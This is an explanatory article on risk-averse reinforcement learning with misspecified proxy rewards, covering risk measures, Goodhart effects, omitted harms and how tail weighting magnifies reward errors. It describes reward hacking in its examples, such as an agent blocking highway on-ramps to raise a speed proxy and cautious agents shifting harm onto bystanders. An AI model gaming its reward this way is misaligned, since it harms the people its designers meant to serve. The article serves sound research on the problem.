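# Risk-averse optimization of a misspecified reward: omitted harms and Goodhart effects in the tails

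## Background: risk measures, proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The return is the sum of the rewards from one run, and the standard aim of training is to maximize the average return. Risk-averse reinforcement learning instead uses an objective that, between two policies with the same average return, prefers the one whose returns are less spread out or whose worst returns are higher. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, name healthcare, finance and autonomous driving among the fields that may need such an objective.

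All of this takes the reward as given, but in practice the reward is a proxy for what people want. Engineers write it by hand or fit it to data, and it can omit or give the wrong weight to things people want from the agent. Researchers disagree about whether aversion to low scores still protects people when the scores are partly wrong. The debate draws on the mathematics of risk, much of which comes from finance, and on the study of how optimizing a measure affects it, which goes back to a remark about monetary policy.

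### One policy, many returns

The same policy can produce different returns on different runs because the starting state varies, the environment responds partly by chance, and the policy itself may randomize. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) explain in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that these sources of variation together induce a distribution over whole runs. The average is only one summary of the resulting returns.

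Their illustration counts harm as a cost. A policy incurs zero cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10, so its mean cost is 10. The policy meets a budget of 25 on the mean, the figure used in the simulated tasks they study, although one run in ten costs four times the budget. The worst tenth of its runs averages 100. A policy that costs 10 in every run has the same mean, but its worst tenth averages 10. Gaps this large also occur in trained agents. On one robot-navigation task, policies from a standard safety algorithm had a mean cost of 19, which is within the budget, and a worst-tenth average of 139.

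### Scoring a distribution of returns

The formulas below use returns, so higher numbers are better and bad outcomes lie in the lower tail of the distribution. To convert the earlier example to returns, suppose that finishing the task earns 100 and any cost is subtracted from that. The policy with rare failures then returns 100 in 90 of 100 runs and 0 in the other 10, so its mean is 90. The steady policy returns 90 every time. For comparison, a third policy with a rare bonus returns 80 in 90 runs and 180 in the other 10, so its mean is also 90.

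One remedy is to subtract a penalty for spread. *R2L* (2025) gives the usual form, where R is the return and λ sets the strength of the penalty:

score = E[R] − λ · Var(R), with λ ≥ 0

For the rare-failure policy, the variance is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900, so with λ = 0.02 the score is 90 − 0.02 × 900 = 72. The rare-bonus policy also scores 72, because deviations above the mean increase variance just as deviations below it do.

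Value-at-risk (VaR) looks at one side only. In finance it is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with only a chosen small probability, such as 1%, and banks have long set limits with it. For returns it is a quantile, which Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, write as

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(R ≤ x) ≥ α

They compare it to a farmer asking how large the harvest will be, with 90% confidence. For the rare-failure policy, VaR is 0 at α = 0.1 and 100 at α = 0.2. At α = 0.2 it would still be 100 if each of the ten bad runs returned minus one million, because a quantile marks where the tail begins and does not measure how bad the returns inside it are.

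Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), or expected shortfall in finance, fills that gap by averaging over the tail:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

CVaR is the average return within the worst fraction α of runs. The rare-failure policy has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.1 and of 50 at α = 0.2, because failures make up half of the worst fifth of runs. Théate and Ernst use a shorter formula, the expected return given that the return is no higher than VaR. It agrees with the integral for continuous distributions but can differ when many runs share the same return. For the rare-failure policy at α = 0.2, it would give 90 instead of 50. Another advantage of CVaR over VaR is that the measured risk of a combination never exceeds the sum of the measured risks of its parts.

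Entropic risk has no cut-off. It weights every outcome exponentially, so that the worst count most:

Ent(β) = (1/β) · log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0

With β = −0.05, the exponential turns a return of 0 into 1 and a return of 100 into about 0.0067, so one failed run carries as much weight as 148 successful ones, and the rare-failure policy scores 44.9. As β approaches zero, the measure approaches the mean. Marthe and colleagues show that near zero it is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. At β = −0.01, that approximation gives 85.5, and the exact score is 84.1. As β goes to minus infinity, only the worst possible return counts.

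One drawback of entropic risk is that the effect of β depends on the units of reward. A value that produces strong caution when returns run to 100 produces almost none when they lie between 0 and 1. Entropic risk appeals to engineers for computational reasons. It is the only one of the nonlinear measures that lets an algorithm work backwards from the end of a run, one step at a time, as it would for the average. The best policy for VaR or CVaR usually depends on how much reward the agent has already collected during the run.

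Economists start from a utility function u that rises ever more slowly, a concave function, and maximize E[u(R)]. Converting the result back into a return gives the certainty equivalent, the sure return that ranks level with the gamble:

CE = u⁻¹(E[u(R)])

With the square root as utility, the rare-failure policy has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so its certainty equivalent is 81. Entropic risk is the certainty equivalent of the exponential utility −exp(βR). Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use a related but broader construction. They take the highest value of η + E[u(R − η)] over all sure amounts η, where u applies to the surplus or shortfall relative to η. Different choices of u yield entropic risk, a mean-variance score or CVaR. For CVaR, u gives a surplus no value and weights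 each unit of shortfall by 1/α.

The scores of the three policies, which all have the same mean, come out as follows.

| Score | Rare failure | Steady | Rare bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Mean minus 0.02 × variance | 72 | 90 | 72 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 0 | 90 | 80 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0 | 90 | 80 |
| Entropic risk, β = −0.05 | 44.9 | 90 | 82.1 |
| Certainty equivalent, square root | 81 | 90 | 88.2 |

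The steady policy ranks first under every measure except the mean. The measures give the rare failure quite different weights, which depend as much on the chosen α, β or λ as on the type of measure.

Changing the risk measure can change an agent's plan. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) place six prizes on a small grid, where farther prizes take longer to reach, and let an agent commit to one. With ordinary discounting of later rewards, an agent that maximizes the mean chooses an even chance of 70 or nothing. A moderately risk-averse agent, using the entropic risk measure, chooses an even chance of 40 or 10, and a more risk-averse one chooses a guaranteed 20.

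Some papers use the opposite signs. In papers on cost, the bad outcomes are in the upper tail. Tetteh and Fleming average the largest tenth of costs, so their CVaR of 100 is a bad result, and lower is better. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that finance and actuarial work commonly use both conventions. Replacing R with −R converts one to the other. The level also flips, so the 1% quantile of returns corresponds to the 99% quantile of losses. Some authors, including Moghimi and colleagues, also write the entropic parameter as a positive number, while Marthe and colleagues use a negative one.

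All these measures are law-invariant, as Mortensen and Talebi define the term, meaning that the score depends only on the probability distribution of the input. Two policies with the same distribution of returns therefore get the same score, even if they differ in ways the return doesn't count.

### Proxy rewards and how they go wrong

The true objective is what people want from the agent, including its effects on those outside the task. The proxy reward is the reward the agent trains on, and the proxy return is the return computed from it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system whose designers may want to improve users' well-being but reward clicks or watch-time because well-being is hard to measure.

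Any difference between the proxy and the true objective is a misspecification. Pan and colleagues sort misspecifications into three types, which they illustrate with road traffic. In their example, the true objective combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, which is meant to limit carbon emissions.

- Wrong weights: the proxy contains both terms but gives acceleration too little weight, and so underprices emissions.
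- Wrong concept: the proxy measures congestion by the average speed of vehicles when what matters is the average time of a commute.
- Wrong scope: the city monitors speeds only on highways, and the congestion moves to local streets.

Researchers built nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents scored lower on the true reward.

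For risk aversion, these types matter less than whether the proxy underweights a harm or omits it, meaning that the proxy has no term for it. The types do not match this distinction neatly. Wrong weights keep a harm in the reward but give it the wrong weight, which omits the harm only if that weight is zero. Wrong scope omits whatever happens outside the monitored area. Wrong concept can either underweight a harm or omit it. Pan and colleagues classify two such proxies as wrong concept: one in the epidemic simulation that ignores the political harm of restrictions, and one in the traffic simulation that substitutes speed for commuting time.

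A misspecified proxy does not always do damage. Researchers reserve the term reward hacking for cases where optimizing the proxy leads to poor results under the true reward, and they have had trouble defining it precisely. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition on how designers choose proxies. Designers picture some ordinary range of behaviour and pick a reward that tracks the objective within it. The definition represents this ordinary behaviour with a base policy, and a reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy achieves a lower true return than the base policy.

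Under a standard model of human driving, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes, so speed qualifies as a proxy for short commutes. An agent that controls a few cars and maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, which keeps the highway clear but leaves drivers stuck on the ramps. In the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. Their definition of a proxy allows this because it doesn't limit how far the proxy and the true reward can diverge in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches.

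Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave an earlier, much stricter definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, since no choice of rooms that scores higher on it has lower true value. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms. They prove that when the agent may choose among all randomized policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies identically. Almost any real proxy fails that test, which is a reason to prefer the definition with a base policy. However, both definitions compare average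 returns, so a policy that passes on average may still do worse than before in its worst runs.

### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is much older than reinforcement learning. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with spreading the new version.

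In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four forms.

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the error in the score, as when a basketball coach drafts players on height alone.
- Extremal: optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge gives false readings above the speed for which its makers designed it.
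- Causal: the proxy and the goal move together without the proxy causing the goal, so that raising the proxy directly leaves the goal where it was.
- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as in the possibly legendary story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the proxy is the goal plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance, the expected goal value is half the proxy score, so a proxy score of 10 corresponds to an expected goal value of 5. Choosing a higher score therefore still gives a better result on average. This depends on the assumption of normality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that heavy-tailed errors can make further optimization useless or harmful.

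*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal form for learned rewards. If good answers tend to be informative, and informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length. Optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers the extremal form harder to anticipate than the regressional one because it brings a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up.

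### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain rewards

A risk measure applies to a random quantity, and the randomness can come from two different sources. Outcome risk is uncertainty about what will happen, taking the reward function as known. Reward uncertainty is uncertainty about which reward function is correct.

Variation between runs and uncertainty about the reward function are easy to confuse because the same arithmetic applies to both. For example, a policy's runs might all be identical, while its designers give 90% credence to a reward function that scores every run at 100 and 10% to one that scores every run at 0. The mean is then 90 and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0, the same as for the rare-failure policy. But the rare-failure policy goes wrong in about ten runs in a hundred, so anyone watching will find out. When the runs are identical, either all of them are bad or none are, and running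 the policy more times doesn't show which.

Let G(run, r) be the return of a run under reward function r. An agent averse to outcome risk fixes r and applies its risk measure across runs. An agent averse to reward uncertainty can first average over runs for each candidate r, then apply the measure across the candidates. With CVaR, it considers the average over the least favourable fraction α of reward functions, weighted by their credence. In the example, an agent that trains only on the first reward function has a return of 100 on every run. Its return distribution has no spread, so its score would be 100 under every measure in the table.

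*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses uncertainty about how the environment behaves. This is separate from misspecification of the reward, because an agent can be cautious about the environment's behavior and still assume that its reward function is correct.

Critics of risk aversion over a proxy reward argue that an omitted harm goes unpenalized however much weight the objective puts on bad returns, and that extra weight on the tails also amplifies any errors the reward contains there. Defenders point to harms that the reward does count. *TAP* (2026), which concerns language-model agents that run code and operate on files, argues that an average hides rare, severe failures and that a risk-averse objective makes training account for them. Others want the caution applied to the reward function itself, so that an agent avoids actions that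 would be terrible under some plausible account of what people want.

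## The view that risk aversion leaves omitted harms unpriced

A risk measure scores only the quantity that designers feed into it, and an omitted harm is not part of that quantity. Let R be the proxy return of one run, and let H be the omitted harm that the run does, in the same units. The true value of the run is

T = R − H

A risk-averse agent maximizes ρ(R), where ρ is the risk measure its designers chose. Because VaR, CVaR, variance and entropic risk are law-invariant, each assigns the same value to any two policies that give R the same distribution, even if one policy harms nobody and the other seriously harms a bystander on every run.

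More caution doesn't break the tie. Even the most risk-averse measure that Mortensen and Talebi describe depends only on the worst proxy return. Caution about how the environment behaves doesn't help either, because H is still missing from the reward.

The score also does not depend on which runs the harm occurs in. Suppose a policy returns 10 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest, and causes an omitted harm of 20 in 10% of runs. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of T is −20 if the harm occurs in the runs that return 0, and −10 if it occurs in runs that return 10. The CVaR of R is 0 in both cases.

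When resources are limited, a harmful policy can score higher than a harmless one instead of tying with it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes, all of which people value, and a proxy that counts only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the agent could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on a counted attribute and raise its score.

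Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People value the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Setting each attribute to 5 gives a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the agent raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero. The proxy score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1. In their own simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, the true total rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever pair of attributes the proxy counts.

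Nothing in this model is random, so the mean, VaR, CVaR and entropic risk of a return all equal the return itself. The theorem therefore applies to a risk-averse agent as it does to any other.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss of utility can be arbitrarily large if no attribute can increase or decrease without limit while people's utility stays above some fixed level. The omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Their model assumes that the agent optimizes completely and that all attributes compete for the same resources, so optimization need not increase a harm that frees no resources for the agent.

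### How caution can move risk onto others

In the cases so far, risk aversion merely fails to help. It can also cause harm, when the safest course for the agent is one that exposes somebody else. Suppose an agent must choose between two policies:

- Policy A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and harms nobody.
- Policy B always returns 8.5, but with probability 0.1 it does an uncounted harm of 20 to bystanders.

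| Score | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the proxy return | 9 | 8.5 | A |
| CVaR of the proxy return, α = 0.1 | 0 | 8.5 | B |
| Mean of the true value | 9 | 6.5 | A |
| CVaR of the true value, α = 0.1 | 0 | −11.5 | A |

An agent that maximizes average proxy return picks A and does no harm, while one that maximizes CVaR picks B. The second agent gives up 0.5 in average proxy return to avoid its own bad runs, and bystanders lose 2 on average as a result.

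Other risk measures lead to the same choice once the agent is cautious enough. The agent chooses B under CVaR at every α below two-thirds, under a variance penalty once λ exceeds about 0.056, and under entropic risk once β falls below about −0.088. Under VaR it chooses B only up to α = 0.1, because above that the quantile for A jumps to 10.

Once the harm is counted, B is worse than A in both the good runs (8.5 against 10) and the worst tenth (−11.5 against 0), so no degree of caution about T would make B preferable. If the harm were smaller than 8.5, CVaR of the true value at α = 0.1 would favour B as well. The mistake is therefore computing steadiness for the agent alone, not preferring steadiness. If the uncounted harm had come from policy A instead, the same cautious agent would have avoided it only by luck.

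People make a similar trade when they buy cars. A heavier vehicle protects its own occupants and endangers the people it hits. Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, measured both effects with police reports of two-vehicle crashes in eight American states. An extra 1,000 pounds in one vehicle raised the probability of a death in the other by 47%. In an estimate that controlled for drivers' age and sex, the extra weight cut the probability of a death in the heavier vehicle by 0.10 percentage points and raised it in the other vehicle by the same amount. The average probability of a death in each vehicle was 0.19%.

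Anderson and Auffhammer found that weight did not predict deaths when two vehicles of equal weight collided. This is evidence against the possibility that weight looks more dangerous than it is because reckless drivers prefer heavy vehicles. In the journal version of *Pounds That Kill* (2014), they estimate the total cost that drivers impose on others through accidents at $136 billion a year.

More recent crashes show that the trade is not always so even. *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organization, examines crashes from 2017 to 2022 involving vehicles up to four years old. For cars lighter than the 4,000-pound average, 500 extra pounds meant 17 fewer driver deaths per million registered vehicle years and at most one more in the cars they hit. For pickups heavier than average, the same increase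 meant about one fewer driver death and seven more in other cars. Choosing extra weight to protect oneself therefore endangers others much more when the vehicle is already heavy.

IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026) reports the same death rate for drivers of midsize SUVs and very large pickups, 24 per million registered vehicle years. The rate for drivers of other vehicles in crashes with them is 46 for the SUVs and 110 for the pickups. A buyer who compared only the risk to their vehicle's own driver would have no reason to prefer either. Part of the gap in other drivers' deaths may reflect how people drive pickups, since IIHS adjusts for drivers' age and sex but not for speed or mileage.

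### When the harm rebounds on the agent

The main reply is that harm to others usually lowers the proxy return too. A robot that runs into someone may damage itself, a company whose system injures people may have to pay, and operators may shut down a dangerous agent. An agent that gives extra weight to its worst runs will therefore try to avoid such harm.

The reply is right about some cases. Suppose a harmless policy returns 8 on every run, and a harmful one returns 9 but does a harm of 20 in a tenth of its runs, which reduces the agent's return by k each time. An agent that maximizes the average avoids the harmful policy only if k is more than 10. With CVaR at α = 0.1, the harmful policy scores 9 − k, so risk aversion lowers this threshold from 10 to 1.

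But the agent loses k, however much the victims lose. In the choice between A and B, a rebound of 5 would lower the CVaR of B to 3.5, which is above A's 0, so the cautious agent would still choose B and cause a harm of 20. It would switch to A only if k were above 8.5. Raising the harm from 20 to 2,000 would not change its choice unless k also rose.

The rebound must also happen often enough to affect the chosen risk measure. If the agent bears the loss in only half of the harmful runs, the loss occurs in 5% of all runs. It then has no effect on VaR at α = 0.1, however large it is, and it has half the weight in CVaR that it would have if the agent bore it in every harmful run.

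Economists who study accident law have examined the gap between the agent's loss and the victim's. A person or firm is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. In an example from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, because the utility cannot lose more than it has.

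Shavell's model makes the effect on caution precise. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident, h the harm and y the injurer's assets. The best level of care for everyone together minimizes

x + p(x) · h

An injurer who must pay for any accident, and who is indifferent to risk, minimizes instead

x + p(x) · min(h, y)

If p(x) = e⁻ˣ and the harm is 10, the best level of care is 2.3, which lowers the probability of an accident to 10%. An injurer with assets of 3 spends 1.1 on care and has an accident with probability 33%. An injurer with assets of 1 or less takes no care. Shavell proves more generally that injurers, including risk-averse ones, take no care when their assets are low enough, and that above that level their care rises with their assets as long as the harm exceeds what they own.

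Risk aversion makes up for some of the shortfall. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, used the same accident function and the same harm of 10, with a concave utility function. Injurers with assets between 9 and 10, who could not quite pay for the harm, took more care than those with 15.6 or more, who could. An injurer with less than 10 has more to lose in an accident with each additional dollar, and so more reason to take care. Once assets exceed 10, additional wealth makes the payment easier to bear, so a richer injurer may take less care. The effect helps when the most an agent can lose is close to the harm, but does little when that loss is a small fraction of the damage the agent can do.

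For a trained agent, the cap on this loss can be very low. If the penalty is shutdown, the agent can lose at most the reward it would still have collected, so a policy that does its damage in the last few steps of a run risks losing almost no reward.

One legal remedy for capped liability is a negligence rule, under which injurers pay only if they took less care than a set standard. Shavell shows that this rule gives injurers a stronger incentive to take care, because meeting the standard removes their liability entirely, and that they will meet it even when their assets fall somewhat short of the harm. But whoever sets the standard has to recognize the harm beforehand.

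Insurance is another remedy, but Shavell explains why even risk-averse people may not buy it voluntarily. The person with $30,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium for full cover on losses they would never have had to bear. Shavell's later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), considers requiring injurers to hold assets or insurance. Compulsory insurance tends to improve injurers' care if insurers can observe that care and to weaken it if they cannot. Either requirement can keep people with few assets from taking part in worthwhile activities.

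These remedies recover very little of the cost of a road death. Anderson and Auffhammer report that 44 American states required drivers to carry $25,000 or less in liability insurance for each person injured. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million, so the required insurance came to at most about 0.4% of the loss.

### Putting other people's welfare into the reward

A more direct remedy is to add the missing term. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this by rewarding an agent for the prospects it leaves to whoever acts after it. They describe those prospects with value functions. A value function V gives the average return that someone can expect from a given state onwards. The agent has a list of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. Its reward is

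- on every step but the last: α₁ · r₁
- on the last step: α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

r₁ is the agent's original reward, s′ is the state where it finishes, and γ is the discount on later rewards. α₁ and α₂, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call caring coefficients, set the weights on the agent's own task and on everyone else, respectively. When α₂ = 0, the reward is the original one.

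They tested the idea in a small grid world where two agents each have to build a box in a factory with one key. Every step deducts a point, and the second agent can't finish if the first leaves with the key. In the version where both agents act at once, the outcomes depended on α₂ as follows.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
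| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent gives almost no weight to the second, it leaves with the key. Returning the key loses the first agent one point and spares the second a loss of 90, so a weight just over 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. Above a weight of 1, the first agent waits for the second to use the key. Waiting loses the first agent 8 points and gains the second 8, so their combined total doesn't change.

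Giving one party too much weight can hurt a third party. In another test, the shortest path to an exit runs through a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever anyone crosses it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, and another agent who comes later must also take the long way round.

Simulated driving gives some evidence from outside grid worlds. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares a self-driving car that plans around its own risk with one that plans around the risk to all road users. Planning around everyone's risk raised the car's own risk cost by 7.45% to 8.71% and significantly reduced the risk cost to others. An altruistic setting did worst because it placed so much risk on the car.

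Adding the term doesn't automatically make a risk-averse agent cautious on other people's behalf, because V is already an average. Suppose that in policy B the harm of 20 happens with a probability of 0.1, after the agent has finished. The added term is then −2 on every run. With both weights set to 1 and no discount, B returns 6.5 for certain, and CVaR at α = 0.1 still prefers it to A. An agent that maximized the average would correctly choose A, which averages 9. CVaR would choose A only if the reward recorded the harm as −20 in the runs where it happens, or if α₂ exceeded 4.25.

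Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that uses the lowest value given by any of the value functions instead of their average. It would fix the choice between A and B if the disaster had its own value function. This is caution about whose interests, or which account of them, the agent should serve, so it resembles the proposal that agents should be averse to uncertainty about the reward. Another variant counts losses relative to the starting state but gives no credit for gains. The variants can lead to different choices. When an agent had to leave a doll somewhere for others to play with, it left the doll close to most of them under the average, where the longest walk for any of them was as short as possible under the lowest value, and where it already was under the rule against losses.

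The method's main drawback is that the agent needs a realistic set of value functions for the other agents, though it need not know how many there are or what actions they can take. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers could get these functions by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but leave the problem open. They warn that with wrong value functions, a policy may appear to help people when it doesn't. Someone must also put different people's gains and losses on a common scale. And because the agent receives the added term only at the end, it may have a reason never to finish if it expects to leave others worse off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step has a negative reward, the agent doesn't discount future rewards and some policy is sure to finish.

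Other researchers try to avoid modelling people at all, by penalizing side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for keeping its own options open. They imagine that after the current task it will receive another, drawn at random, which consists of reaching some particular state of the world. The extra reward is its average prospect of success:

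extra reward = β · D · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is higher the sooner the agent could complete that task from state s. D is 1 at the end of a run and smaller before that, and β, which is unrelated to entropic risk here, sets the weight. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer do any task that needs the vase, so it loses reward. Simply penalizing irreversible actions works less well. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which is irreversible, and once the agent has done that, the penalty gives it no further reason to avoid setting fire to the kitchen.

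The extra reward can also give the agent an incentive to interfere with people. If a person is eating, the agent gains by taking the food away, because future tasks that involve the food will be impossible once it is eaten. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that did nothing from the start, and giving credit only for tasks that both could still complete. They prove that this works in deterministic environments, and in their grid worlds the agent avoided both side effects and interference.

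Such a penalty needs no information about what people value, but this limits which harms it covers. It measures how many states the agent can still reach and how quickly. It doesn't apply to a harm that leaves both unchanged, such as temporary pain, and it may be as large for a trivial permanent change as for a terrible one. It is therefore most useful against irreversible damage that nobody thought to list.

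Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people keep revising the proxy as conditions change, and show that in their model this can produce value even under adversarial assumptions. But *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on their model, finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even when the agent values every attribute people value. In a simple example, the state with the highest proxy score is the one people value least, and nearly all the probability concentrates on that state as optimization grows stronger.

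## The view that tail weighting magnifies errors in the reward

A reward can also be wrong about things it does count. It may give a harmless run a terrible score, or a disastrous run a good one. An agent that maximizes the average return gives every run equal weight, so a mistake about 2% of runs has 2% of the weight. An agent that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.05 considers only the worst-scoring 5% of its runs and gives each of them 20 times as much weight, including any that the reward scored wrongly.

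### How far an error can move CVaR

Let R be the proxy return of a run and T its true return. Then

|CVaR(α) of R − CVaR(α) of T| ≤ (1/α) · E|R − T|

The right-hand side is the average size of the error, multiplied by 20 at α = 0.05 and by 100 at α = 0.01. For the mean, the multiplier is 1.

Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, prove this inequality in an appendix to a study of how shops should order stock. The proof uses the version of CVaR that weights each unit of shortfall by 1/α, which Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, write for returns as

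CVaR(α) = the highest value, over all thresholds b, of b − (1/α) · E[max(b − R, 0)]

The last term is the average shortfall below b. Replacing R with T changes the shortfall on any run by at most |R − T|, so it changes the value at each threshold by at most (1/α) · E|R − T|. The maximum over thresholds therefore changes by at most the same amount.

Errors reach this limit when they are concentrated in the tail. Suppose a policy truly returns 10 on every run, but the reward wrongly gives −100 to 2% of them. The average error is 0.02 × 110 = 2.2, and the mean falls by that amount, from 10 to 7.8. The worst-scoring 5% of runs consist of the 2% at −100 and another 3% at 10, so CVaR is

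(0.02 × −100 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = −34

It has fallen by 44, exactly 20 times the average error. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses a similar construction, with a rare large error inside the tail, and also gets the full factor.

If the reward instead gives every run 2.2 too little, CVaR and the mean both fall by 2.2. If the reward gives 2% of the runs 110 too much, the mean rises by 2.2 while CVaR stays at 10. Tail weighting can therefore magnify an error, leave it unchanged or remove it, depending on which runs the error affects.

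Entropic risk has no fixed limit of this kind. With β = −0.05, the same false scores of −100 lower it from 10 to −25.4, a fall of about 16 times the average error. If the false scores were −200, the multiple would be about 31, and it approaches 50 as the false scores get worse, while for CVaR it stays at 20.

Tail weighting magnifies real harm as much as it magnifies errors in the reward, so magnification isn't a fault in itself. In an example from Ni and Lai, a run returns 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and CVaR is 1 − p/α when p is at most α. At α = 0.05, cutting the failure rate from 2% to 1% raises the mean by 0.01 and CVaR by 0.2. This extra incentive to prevent rare failures is the purpose of tail weighting. Magnification becomes a problem when errors make up a larger share of the tail than of all runs.

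*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that optimizing CVaR is equivalent to optimizing the average under the worst modelling errors within a given limit. At α = 0.05, the agent plans as if the true probability of any run could be up to 20 times what it believes. This protects it when it has underestimated the probability of a bad outcome, but not when a score is wrong. In the example above, it plans as if the false scores of −100 occurred in 40% of runs instead of 2%, which again gives −34.

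Ni and Lai extend the analysis to agents that learn their reward from people's comparisons of runs, when an adversary reverses some of the answers. They bound how much total CVaR the agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. If all K answers are honest, the main term in the bound grows with √(K/α). If the adversary reverses C of them, the bound gains a term that grows with C/α. Lowering α from 1 (the average) to 0.05 multiplies the term for ordinary noise by about 4.5 and the term for reversed answers by 20.

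These are upper limits for one algorithm, and actual losses can be much smaller. In Ni and Lai's simulations, an agent that assumed honest answers could lose less than agents designed to withstand corruption, but its confidence range for the reward became unreliable once enough answers were false.

### False alarms and missed harms

The inequality treats overly harsh and overly generous scores alike, but they affect an agent differently. A false alarm, meaning a harmless run that the reward scores as terrible, enters the measured tail. In 1,000 runs of the policy above, about 20 are false alarms. The tail at α = 0.05 contains 50 runs, so false alarms make up about 40% of the runs that determine the score.

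When a reward misses a harm, it scores a terrible run as ordinary. The run drops out of the measured tail, so the size of the harm makes no difference. This always happens with harms the reward omits, but it can also happen with harms the reward has a term for. For example, a reward may penalize a robot for collisions but rely on a sensor that covers only the robot's front.

Together, the two errors can make a risk-averse optimizer choose the more dangerous policy. Policy P, from the previous example, truly returns 10 on every run, but the reward function assigns −100 to 2% of its runs. Policy Q scores 7 on every run, but it truly loses 100 in 2% of them.

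| Score | Policy P | Policy Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the proxy return | 7.8 | 7 | P |
| CVaR of the proxy return, α = 0.05 | −34 | 7 | Q |
| Mean of the true return | 10 | 4.86 | P |
| CVaR of the true return, α = 0.05 | 10 | −35.8 | P |

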